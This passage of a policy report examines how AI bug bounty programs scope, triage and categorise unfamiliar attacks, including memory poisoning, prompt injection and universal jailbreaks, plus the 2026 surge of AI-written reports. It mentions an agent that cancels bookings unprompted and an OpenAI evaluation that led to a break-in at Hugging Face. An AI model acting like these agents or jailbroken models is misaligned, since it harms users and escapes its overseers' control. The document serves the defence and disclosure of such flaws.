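The attack as a whole falls just short of the threshold, although each stage is well above it. The researcher could argue that saving the memory is itself the harmful action, but that is a weaker claim about harm.

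All four sets of rules, two of which are Google's, would require the researcher to trace the attack to its consequences, but none would require staff to recognize the term "memory poisoning". Microsoft (2026) has made this explicit for its bounties. Since October 20, 2026, it has assessed each report as Complete or Not Complete, and it may pay more for complete ones. A complete report explains who the attacker is, what conditions the attack needs, what the attacker could accomplish and what the attack affects. Microsoft judges completeness from the first submission, so a researcher who first reports only the false memory and adds the misdirected order later could earn less.

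Microsoft still judges severity and impact separately, and a complete report may earn nothing. A complete report must also state the type of vulnerability. This could be difficult for someone whose finding has no agreed name, though a broad label such as "prompt injection" would presumably be enough.

### Why 20 trials cannot settle a 50% rule

A success threshold makes triage easier. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that when Google staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behavior happens only about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works half the time, five independent attempts give staff a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1% of the time, they need 299 attempts for a 95% chance.

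It is much harder to establish that an attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement sets no number of attempts. Suppose the researcher runs the furniture attack 20 times and it succeeds 11 times, or 55%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate (0.55), n is the number of trials (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With these numbers, the formula becomes:

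(0.646 ± 0.238) / 1.192

The interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 34% to 74%, so 20 trials are too few to tell which side of the threshold the rate is on.

The researcher would need at least 15 successes in 20 trials to put the whole interval above 50%, or about 385 trials if the observed rate stayed at 55%. Running that many trials may be feasible for a chatbot prompt, but it is tedious for an attack that involves planting a memory, starting a new conversation and placing an order.

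OpenAI could avoid the statistics by requiring ten successes in 20 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would then pass about 24% of the time, while one with a rate of 60% would fail about 13% of the time. These error rates may be acceptable for deciding on a modest reward, but failing this test is a poor reason to ignore a serious flaw.

Even a large sample describes only the system that the researcher tested. Brown and Jaycox note that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that a problem can disappear and reappear as a model's tuning changes. A researcher could accurately report that an attack works 55% of the time, and staff could later find that it works 30% of the time.

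The success rate is also a poor measure of total harm. If 10,000 users' assistants read a page containing an attack that works 10% of the time, it will succeed against about 1,000 users. The 50% rule is easier to defend as a way to keep reports reproducible than as a measure of which flaws matter.

### In Scope by Default

Microsoft has also used an impact test to cover products that no bounty program named. Tom Gallagher, who leads engineering at the company's security response center, announced the change at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, a critical vulnerability is eligible for a reward if it has a "direct and demonstrable impact" on the company's online services, whether the faulty code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. New online services are in scope as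 soon as Microsoft releases them.

Microsoft calls this approach "In Scope by Default". The company reasons that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit, and that vulnerabilities often emerge where components from different sources meet. The approach suits AI assistants, which often combine a model, outside tools and open-source software. The policy doesn't authorize all kinds of testing, and researchers still have to follow Microsoft's rules of engagement.

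The requirement that a flaw be critical could exclude many AI reports. If staff applied the AI severity table, they would rate a prompt injection that needed one click as important rather than critical, and the researcher would have to rely on an existing bounty program. Whether the false-memory finding earned a reward could depend on whether staff counted asking for a summary as user interaction.

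The first results are encouraging. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* says Microsoft received over 300 extra reports and has paid more than $800,000 for flaws that its bounties did not cover before. This shows that researchers find valuable flaws outside a company's product lists. But the figures cover open-source software, third-party components and cloud services as well as AI, so they don't show how many of the flaws involve AI or an unfamiliar attack type.

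*Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) gives totals of over $20 million and 2,531 eligible reports for the year to June 2026. The $800,000 paid for newly eligible vulnerabilities was about 4% of that money, although the policy was in force for only about half the year. It comes to roughly $2,700 per additional report, compared with $7,900 per eligible report overall. That average is surprisingly low for a policy restricted to critical flaws, perhaps because the 300 additional reports include many for which Microsoft paid nothing.

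### Harms that the tests miss

An impact test covers only the harms its writers had in mind. Microsoft's severity levels describe what "an attacker" can do, and Google's 2025 categories describe attacks on victims, so neither clearly covers the trip-booking agent, which cancels reservations without any attacker being involved.

Microsoft's AI table has no severity level for making a system unavailable, so staff would have to assess the crashing model file under the company's ordinary security rules. Google's program covers denial of service only if it persists and affects other users, so a file that crashes one person's program until they restart it would probably not qualify.

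Impact tests also discourage early warnings. If the assistant in the furniture example could save memories but not place orders, the researcher would have much less harm to show. The company might reject the report, then add a shopping feature six months later that makes the harm possible. MITRE can catalogue a technique as feasible before anyone has used it in a real attack, but a bounty panel has little reason to pay for a report of harm that the current product can't cause.

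Harmful content is the largest gap. Microsoft covers it in a separate table and decides whether an issue is in scope for investigation, but doesn't assign it a severity. Staff consider how detailed the model's answer is, whether the information is already available and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft can therefore investigate some reports that it can't grade on its security scale. Google and OpenAI generally send such reports elsewhere or refuse them.

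### The dispute over jailbreak reports

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons why Google left jailbreaks out of its program. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. They are also hard to deduplicate, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so complete mitigation may be impossible. OpenAI's requirement of "discrete remediation steps" for unlisted flaws suggests a similar concern, because blocking one prompt may leave thousands of variants that still work.

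Google agrees that jailbreaks matter. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge their "real, negative effects", and TechRadar notes that Google still asks for reports of them through the feedback buttons in its products. The disagreement is about whether these reports belong in a bounty program, and whether the feedback buttons work as an alternative.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research program, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but are also parties to the dispute.

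Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a jailbreak can have victims even if it affects only the user's own session. Someone who gets a model to help with a weapon may harm people who have never used the product. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They also note that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its launch. A test based only on access to another user's data or privileges is therefore too narrow.

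A policy can include an impact test for this kind of harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, Microsoft's content table covers information that is "not readily available publicly". In 2023, Google similarly excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible. Both tests depend on how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Applying such a test is demanding, however, because staff need expert knowledge to judge whether an answer is accurate and new, and a secure way to handle it if it is both.

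Google's point about endless variants is harder to answer. A program could accept only universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. This would exclude a prompt that only makes a chatbot swear. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. That is alarming for safety and supports Google's worry about duplicates. A program would need a rule for deciding when two combinations count as the same finding. Google planned to fund researchers to study that problem and ways to classify the impact of jailbreaks.

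Barton-Cooper and Gleave also disagree with Google about fixes. They write that Google considers long-term work across several disciplines necessary, but they say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If so, a report can lead to a useful fix even when the model remains vulnerable to other classes.

Google's rules for other kinds of misuse also weaken its case for excluding jailbreaks. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google says that abuse risks are often inherent to product features, which need protections against large-scale exploitation and often should not be disabled. If Google can pay for reports of those risks, the lack of a simple fix is not enough reason to exclude jailbreaks.

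The alternative channels seem inadequate for serious findings. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they could label a response as unsafe but could not describe the method, and they received no acknowledgment. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports for fear that a written record could help someone sue them. They may be right, but an overworked or badly organized team could also leave reports unanswered.

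The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have taken a more cautious position. They worked together on AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far disclosure practices from cybersecurity can help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they suggest principles for programs, with and without bounties, for reporting ways around a model's safeguards.

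Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the specialists' advice. They expect such programs to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage responsible disclosure, but warn that triaging reports takes significant work. They advise developers to start with good basic security and fix the weaknesses they can find themselves. Developers should then set a clear scope and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. The specialists leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. Google raised the same difficulty, but the specialists treat it as a subject for research, not a reason to refuse reports.

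Some private bounties already set their scope partly by harm. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes programs, apparently Anthropic's, that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. The company behind them also opened a public form for universal jailbreaks and specified a test question that a successful attack had to make the model answer. With a fixed question, staff can check whether an attack worked, whatever technique the researcher used, instead of arguing about possible harm.

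These programs reach far fewer people than an ordinary disclosure policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers must be accepted into OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks and sign nondisclosure agreements. The agreements can prevent researchers from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and may prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade reports against criteria that the researchers cannot see. An impact test is much less useful to researchers who don't know how much impact the company requires.

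Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also want agreements that keep dangerous details secret but let researchers discuss their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Anthropic already comes close to this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies, though Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar work on other catastrophic risks, for which companies still use their own scales.

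## How companies look for new attack types and revise their lists

An impact test lets a company accept an attack that nobody has named, but someone still has to find the attack and report it. Companies wait for reports, run contests, employ their own testers and work with government institutes. They publish many figures on how many flaws they learn of this way, but almost no figures on how many are of a new type.

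### Reports and bonuses

The simplest method is to leave the list open and see what people report. In the year after Google published its 2023 criteria, it received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one in six led a product team to act, which is similar to the rate in Google's other bounties. Brown and Jaycox don't say how many reports fell outside the five named categories, so it's unclear whether the entry for unlisted flaws produced any of the reports that led to action.

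Google also found that many researchers were working on flaws it had excluded, especially jailbreaks. But a company learns this only if people report findings it has said it won't pay for. A researcher who reads the list carefully may never report an excluded finding. A traveler whose AI agent cancels a hotel booking will probably complain to customer support, where nobody is looking for new kinds of flaws.

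Bonuses for novelty could encourage people to search in unfamiliar places. Google's multipliers for quality and novelty can raise a reward by half. Most other bonuses reward something other than novelty. Microsoft doubles its Copilot rewards to attract high-impact research. OpenAI added a multiplier for high-quality reports in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A separate loyalty program pays larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers.

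A percentage bonus also depends on the base reward, so a 50% bonus adds nothing if staff reject an unfamiliar finding because they can't work out what harm it does.

### Contests and campaigns

Contests get many skilled people to test a few products for a short time. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions to the company's first contest, which covered Copilot and cloud services. Microsoft awarded $1.6 million of a possible $4 million. It also trained nearly 100 researchers, partly through sessions on AI bugs with its AI Red Team. The 2026 contest drew about 700 submissions and paid $2.3 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*.

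More than 80 of the 2026 findings were high-impact flaws, but there is no public sign that the contest found a new type of vulnerability. The types Microsoft has described are familiar. SC Media mentions exposed credentials, access to other customers' data, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf. Security teams knew about all three long before language models.

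One reason may be how Microsoft selected participants. It invited up to 45 people to the 2026 live event. Some qualified through earlier rewards for critical or high-impact findings in cloud or AI, and others through a two-month preliminary challenge, from which Microsoft chose the researchers who had earned the most money. This favors people who are good at finding what Microsoft already values over those with unusual findings that staff had trouble pricing.

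Google's invitation-only events, called bugSWAT, have a similar record. According to Google's review of the year, the first one devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year of Google's ordinary program for generative AI. The Tokyo participants may have been more skilled, or the rewards more generous. Google's figures don't separate new types of attack from new examples of old ones.

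Campaigns on new features are a more promising idea, because every new ability gives attackers new ways to attack. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. It had already run limited-time promotions in 2025, when its *Security on the path to AGI* announced a higher top reward for critical findings. But a short campaign favors flaws that appear quickly, and could easily miss one that arises months later, when the company connects the feature to another product.

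Other campaigns specify the harm but leave the method open. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants have to defeat a predefined biosafety challenge, but they can use a technique that nobody has seen before. They may well find new ways to jailbreak a model, but they won't find a new kind of harm because OpenAI chose the harm in advance.

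### Testers with inside access

A company's own red team can examine unreleased products and internal records that outsiders never see. Companies increasingly use AI for this work. Kotsovinos and Flynn credit Google's AI tools with finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the supplier) in well-tested software. In November 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a security sprint in which its teams and researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to test its defenses.

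A zero-day vulnerability can still belong to a very old type. A program that searches code for memory errors may find thousands of unknown flaws without revealing a new category. Internal teams may also share the designers' assumptions about how people will use a product.

Internal tests sometimes reveal behavior that nobody was looking for. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI learned about the threat through a damaging incident, although OWASP had listed "Rogue Agents" seven months earlier.

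Government institutes can bring an outsider's perspective while having some of an insider's access. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes joint work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute's US counterpart, CAISI. The two developers gave testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which makes it possible to find weaknesses that an ordinary user would find only by luck. The institute also wants to help governments understand AI's risks, so its testers have reason to look at dangers that a company's bounty excludes.

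The arrangement depends on the developers' voluntary cooperation, though, and covers very few companies. The institute says the work identifies vulnerabilities and strengthens safeguards, but its announcement doesn't include an example of an attack type that the testers discovered first.

### Selling exploits to someone else

Researchers can also sell a finding to an outside buyer. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* offers four levels of reward, based on what an exploit can do, how reproducible it is and how many systems it affects:

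| Severity | Reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | Unsafe output from a single prompt, minor policy violations |
| Medium | $2,500 | Attacks over several turns, or ones that work on different providers' models |
| High | $5,000 | Leaks of training data, misuse of a model's tools |
| Severe | $15,000 | Running code remotely, leaking data between customers |

The bottom level is the most unusual because it pays for things that many AI developers refuse to consider. 0DIN can also compare findings across developers. If the same trick works on models from three companies, each company might treat it as a minor oddity, but 0DIN can see that it is a general weakness.

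0DIN turns validated submissions into tests and sells them to customers, along with a feed of attack information. Subscribers can use these to check their own products for attacks that nobody has reported to them. But the business depends on exploits that 0DIN can package as repeatable tests. The trip-booking agent's cancellations might qualify if one web page reliably caused them. A harm that emerged gradually over months of conversations would be much harder to sell as a test.

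The prices are also less clear than the table suggests. The same page lists system-prompt extraction at the $2,500 level, but 0DIN's scope page lists it at $100, so researchers have good reason to ask for a preliminary answer first.

### How a report could become a category

No company has published a complete account of how a report that fits no listed category leads to a new one, though Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each documented parts of the process. Outsiders have to infer the rest, and the order of the steps may vary. The trip-booking agent is a useful test because its cancellations involve no attacker.

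Staff first have to reproduce the cancellations, a step Google has described in the most detail. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear video may not be enough. Google wanted a way to collect the necessary technical details without invading users' privacy. It hasn't said how many times staff try before giving up.

They then have to establish harm. The companies publish their impact tests, so this step is well documented for familiar harms. Outsiders can only infer how staff assess a harm that appears in none of the tables. For the booking agent, staff would presumably ask whether the user lost money and whether the agent had permission to cancel anything.

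The report also needs a team to take responsibility for it. OpenAI says its safety and security bounty teams may pass reports to each other, depending on scope and ownership. Finding the right team is harder when the problem involves another company. If a travel site built its agent on another company's model, the site's engineers could make the agent ask before canceling, but only the model's developer could change how the model interprets the page. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the travel site forward relevant reports or tell researchers which AI services they use. They also say that ordinary bug reports may go to software engineers and AI reports to data scientists, and suggest studying this.

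One odd report doesn't justify a category, so staff need to look for similar ones. Microsoft's promise to follow trends in submitted cases implies that its staff do. The company hasn't said how many cases make a trend, or whether staff search the reports they rejected. If staff had filed three reports of unwanted cancellations under "hallucination", "user error" and "customer support", a search for any one of those labels would miss the pattern.

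The new type then needs a name. Staff would group the cancellations with different reports if the name described the cause, such as "misread instructions", rather than the effect, such as "unauthorized changes". In 2023, Microsoft explained why it chose one such name, as described below, but did not say who chose it.

A company usually sets a severity next, but it can publish a category without one, as Microsoft did for harmful content. Microsoft's tables show the severity levels that staff assign to security flaws, but not how the company chose those levels.

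A company can publish an individual flaw or the category it belongs to. OpenAI documents the first process well for flaws that receive a CVE ID. It reserves the ID, shares it with the researcher, lists the flaw on a public page after disclosure, and credits the researcher on request. To publish the category, a company must change its disclosure policy. None of the three companies describes telling the first person to report a flaw that it led to a new category, or reconsidering that person's reward.

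When a company adds a category to its list, it could feasibly reconsider reports of that type that it had recently rejected. OpenAI did something similar when it raised its security rewards in November 2026, applying the new ranges to pending reports and paying the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

### Microsoft's revisions

Microsoft has the longest public history of revising an AI category list. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote its first guidance on triaging attacks on machine learning, organized around *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy one of them had co-written. In August 2023, Microsoft announced three new top-level categories in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It has since revised the categories again and added a table of harmful content.

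| Subject | November 2019 | August 2023 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | "Neural net reprogramming" is similar | Command injection | Prompt injection |
| Altered inputs | Two entries, one for physical objects | Input perturbation | Input perturbation |
| Poisoning | Data poisoning, plus supply-chain and backdoor attacks | Data poisoning and model poisoning | No entry |
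| Copying a model | Model stealing | Model stealing | Model theft |
| Identifying training records | Membership inference | Membership inference | Membership inference |
| Extracting a system prompt | No entry | Prompt extraction | Explicitly not a vulnerability |
| Harmful content | No entry | No entry | Separate table with 11 categories |

The 2019 guidance covered only deliberate attacks, although the taxonomy behind it also included accidental failures. The booking agent's cancellations would therefore have been outside its scope from the start. But the guidance did describe an attack similar to prompt injection, almost three years before that term came into use. In "neural net reprogramming", an attacker uses a specially crafted query to make a system perform a task its creator never intended. Marshall and colleagues treated this as abuse that might lead Microsoft to close an account.

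In 2023, Microsoft avoided the name "prompt injection" to make clear that adding text to a prompt isn't a vulnerability unless the text substantially changes what the model does, and to include commands hidden in images. The current version of its list uses "prompt injection", but keeps the first point by requiring a specific security impact. Microsoft hasn't explained the change, but it probably switched because others were using that name.

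Microsoft's treatment of system prompts changed more. In 2023, it rated the severity of extracting a system prompt by how confidential the prompt was. It now says that extracting one isn't a vulnerability, though a column heading in the same document still includes the phrase "data classification of system prompts", apparently left over from the earlier version.

Microsoft has also dropped its category for poisoning without giving a reason, so an unlisted attack type is not always a new one. Microsoft may assess such attacks under its general security rules, which in 2023 already covered direct tampering with a model's stored weights. Anyone who now reports a poisoned training set has to rely on those rules or on Microsoft's open-ended clause.

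The content table is the largest addition and the only one whose origin Microsoft states. It lists "key areas of concern identified during our safety review process", so the categories came from an internal review. For security flaws, Microsoft said in 2023 that it would monitor the field and add types as needed. It now says that submitted cases will guide the updates.

### Google's revisions

In October 2023, Google named five types of attack: prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation, adversarial perturbation and model theft. Only model theft is still a named category in the program Google launched in October 2025. The other seven categories describe effects, such as changing a victim's account. Google has therefore reorganized its list more than extended it, and many attacks eligible under an old heading should still be eligible under a new one.

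Kotsovinos and Flynn said Google created the new program to make clear, in a single set of rules, which AI issues were in scope. They also gave a technical reason for excluding harmful content. The feedback buttons in Google's products record details, such as the model's version and the user's context, that safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. This reason follows from a problem Brown and Jaycox had described ten months earlier, that staff often lacked the details to reproduce a report.

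Google's planned grants for research on jailbreaks and other excluded flaws are the clearest public example of a company offering to pay people to investigate a type of flaw it might later accept. But jailbreaks remained out of scope in the 2025 program, and Google has not published any classification that the grants produced.

The most interesting new category is "context manipulation", which probably includes planting false memories. In 2025, Google also added rewards for flaws in AI features to its separate Chrome program.

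Google does not appear to have revised its AI categories in 2026, but it changed other programs in response to a surge in AI-generated reports. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* describes a shift in rewards towards complex flaws that still require human expertise. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that in October Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source program.

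### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, and participants found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to Pringle's *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023). The company excluded safety problems with its models, saying these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

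Almost three years later, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepted some of them. It listed three groups of problems: harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls, for example to evade a ban. The two open-ended clauses were also new. OpenAI said that the ways to misuse AI change as quickly as the technology.

This was in addition to the security bounty, which continued. OpenAI also kept part of its original objection by requiring unlisted flaws to have "discrete" remedies and continuing to exclude jailbreaks.

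### What 205 policy changes show

Other companies also revise their policies, though these three are unusually active. Piao and colleagues compared archived versions and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, an average of about 4.5 each. Over 57% of the changes concerned scope or eligibility. Changes to what vendors accept made up 38% of the total, and changes to what they refuse made up 19%.

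Many more vendors made AI-related changes after ChatGPT appeared. Three did so in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 by August. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to how it evaluates and prices reports.

Few of the changes introduced a new attack type. Piao and colleagues counted 31 changes to definitions of vulnerability types, about 15% of the total. Many vendors were still deciding whether to accept reports of AI vulnerabilities, and usually refined the types and rewards later. In 2024, for example, 15 changes added AI vulnerabilities to a policy for the first time, but only seven defined which types were eligible or ineligible. The totals therefore show that policies change often, but not that vendors quickly add newly discovered attacks. Piao and colleagues also didn't record what prompted each change, and they couldn't observe private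 bounties or internal testing.

### Whether the searches find new types earlier

To show that a method finds new attack types early, a company would have to reveal when it first received an example of one. Outsiders could then compare that date with when the attack was first described publicly and when the company added it to its list. Normally, only the last two dates are public.

Memory poisoning shows how hard it is to tell what leads a company to add a category. Rehberger publicly demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's memory in May 2024. Google held its Tokyo event in April 2025 and added "context manipulation" to its public list that October. MITRE added memory poisoning to ATLAS the same month, no later than Google. Google hasn't said why it created the category. Reports from Tokyo may have persuaded it, or staff may have read about Rehberger's work.

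A company could know about an attack long before listing it. It might fix the flaw quietly, accept similar reports under a general rule, and avoid naming the type for fear of helping attackers. Contests and red teams may therefore be finding new attacks despite the lack of public evidence. That lack is still a good reason to doubt companies that cite submissions and payments as proof that they are keeping up with new threats.

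No company appears to have said publicly that a report of an unlisted problem led it to add a category. Microsoft comes closest, because it promises to learn from submitted cases, but it hasn't named a case that changed its list. In its current table, it instead cites published research for seven of its eight types of AI security flaw, some of it from as early as 2013. It gives no source for the eighth, input extraction, in which an attacker recovers what other users typed.

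Outside researchers clearly influence the list, but their influence is mostly visible only when they publish. One of the list's references for prompt injection is Rehberger's 2023 work. If Rehberger had sent those findings to Microsoft privately and never published them, the public could not know that they had affected the list.

The CWE catalogue credits and dates the proposals behind an entry. A company could add similar notes to its category list without revealing how any attack works.

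## What an open list costs

A company with an open list has to read reports of problems the list doesn't name. Some reveal a new kind of attack, but others describe a harmless oddity or a flaw that doesn't exist, and reviewing them leaves staff less time for reports of listed attacks. A closed list saves much of that work and also has advantages for researchers.

### The case for a closed list

Under a closed list, researchers know before they start which findings could earn a reward, though they may not know how much. In July 2026, GitHub replaced its reward ranges with a single sum for each level of severity, explaining that ranges "create uncertainty for researchers and overhead for our team" (GitHub, 2026). An open-ended clause creates more uncertainty than a range, because a report outside the listed categories may earn nothing.

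Staff can also refuse irrelevant reports quickly. For example, GitHub publishes a rule about reports that one of its services runs software with a known vulnerability. It considers them only if the vulnerability has been public for 30 days and the researcher demonstrates an actual impact. Staff can check the date in seconds, but they need much longer to decide whether an AI agent's odd behavior causes "plausible and material harm", as OpenAI requires.

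Precise rules also make answers more consistent. Two employees will agree on whether 30 days have passed, but they might disagree about which harms are material. The company could then pay one researcher thousands of dollars for a finding much like one it refused the month before. But a list like Atlassian's makes decisions consistent only by category name, so staff can refuse a disastrous unlisted flaw for the same reason as a trivial one.

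### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of two kinds of law. A rule defines what is allowed before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard leaves that to be decided afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. Standards typically cost more to apply, both for people who have to guess what the law requires and for the courts that judge them.

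The better choice therefore depends on how often a case comes up. Suppose that a rule costs F more to write than a standard, that deciding one case costs r under the rule and s under the standard, and that there will be n cases. The rule is cheaper overall if:

F < n(s − r)

In an invented example, a company spends $6,000 of staff time writing a new category, with a definition, severity levels and exclusions, which cuts the cost of deciding a report from $400 to $100. The company recovers its $6,000 after 20 reports (6,000 ÷ 300). If it redesigns the product after only eight reports and the category becomes useless, it has lost $3,600. A standard therefore suits rare or changing cases better. Prompt injection is common enough to deserve a category, but the trip-booking agent's unwanted cancellations may not be.

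An open list combines rules for the listed types of flaw with a standard for everything else. Adding categories to a closed list doesn't have the same effect. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how much detail a law contains and when someone supplies it as separate questions. A company could write 50 detailed categories and still have no way to consider a flaw that fits none of them.

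Kaplow's analysis also points to a drawback beyond the triage budget. People are more likely to follow a rule than a standard if they can more easily find out what the rule means for them. Similarly, researchers who want a predictable income will look for listed flaws. An open-ended clause may therefore bring in accidental discoveries but lead few people to search for new attack types.

An important difference from law is that a company interprets its own open-ended clause and pays if it decides in the researcher's favor, while a court interpreting a standard is normally independent of both sides. A vague clause can therefore save the company money as well as drafting time.

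### When an unlisted report is worth checking

The following example also uses invented numbers. Checking an unlisted report costs $400, and missing a real flaw costs $50,000. If p is the share of unlisted reports that are real, checking them pays when:

p × $50,000 > $400

This is true when p is above 0.8%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports when the share falls from 5% to 0.5%, and when the company then adds a cheaper first look.

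| Real reports | Method | Cost of checking | Losses avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Full check of every report | $400,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,100,000 |
| 0.5% | Full check of every report | $400,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |
| 0.5% | $50 first look, then a full check of what remains | $91,800 | $250,000 | $158,200 |

The first look in this example removes 90% of the worthless reports and none of the real ones, so only about 105 reports need a full check. In practice, it would make mistakes. If it rejected two of the five real flaws, the company would still be $59,000 better off than if it refused everything. But the rejected flaws would probably be the strangest ones, which are the main reason to have an open list.

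The share of reports that describe real flaws can fall even if researchers find as many flaws as before. If a company used to receive 50 such reports out of 1,000 and now receives 50 out of 10,000, the share has fallen from 5% to 0.5%.

No company has published this share for unlisted reports. One in six early reports on Google's generative AI products led to action, about 20 times the break-even share in the example. But the Google figure includes reports of listed types and predates the surge in AI-written reports.

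The $50,000 is also hard to estimate, because it should include only the harm that the company would prevent by reading this particular report. The report would be worth much less if the company's own testers would have found the flaw a week later, and far more if the flaw would have exposed every customer's records.

### The flood of reports in 2026

AI tools have made it easy to produce a report that looks professional, whether or not the flaw exists. Google started asking for stronger proof in its open-source bounty program in March 2026. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that many submissions contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, or described bugs that hardly affected security. The Internet Bug Bounty had paused submissions by May, according to ThaiCERT.

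Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once. The limit became public in August, but *Apple Caps Bug Reports After Surge in Fake AI Security Flaws* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) dates it to June and says researchers who reach it must wait 30 days. They can ask Apple for a higher limit at any time. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Apple hasn't disclosed what the limit is.

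The cap soon blocked real findings from Bynario, a security start-up with seven employees. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, and Apple patched one of those flaws that November. In 2026, Bynario sent five more before reaching the limit. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, and that the limit kept it from reporting an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. 9to5Mac reports that Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story.

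GitHub limited how many reports newcomers can submit and cut its public rewards. Since July 27, researchers without a sufficient track record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they build that record. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public program, down from a range that started at $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). An invitation-only program pays $30,000 or more. Researchers can qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

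On July 30, the CVE Program held an online forum on flaws found with AI. According to its notes (CVE Program, 2026), some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before and described triage as the main bottleneck. Several said that wrong reports now looked as polished as correct ones, so staff could no longer reject them at a glance.

A minority of participants noticed no meaningful change, and others said AI had improved the proofs of concept they received. The respondents had chosen to attend a forum on the subject, and the organizers called their poll a beta test, so the tenfold figure is an anecdote from the worst-affected teams.

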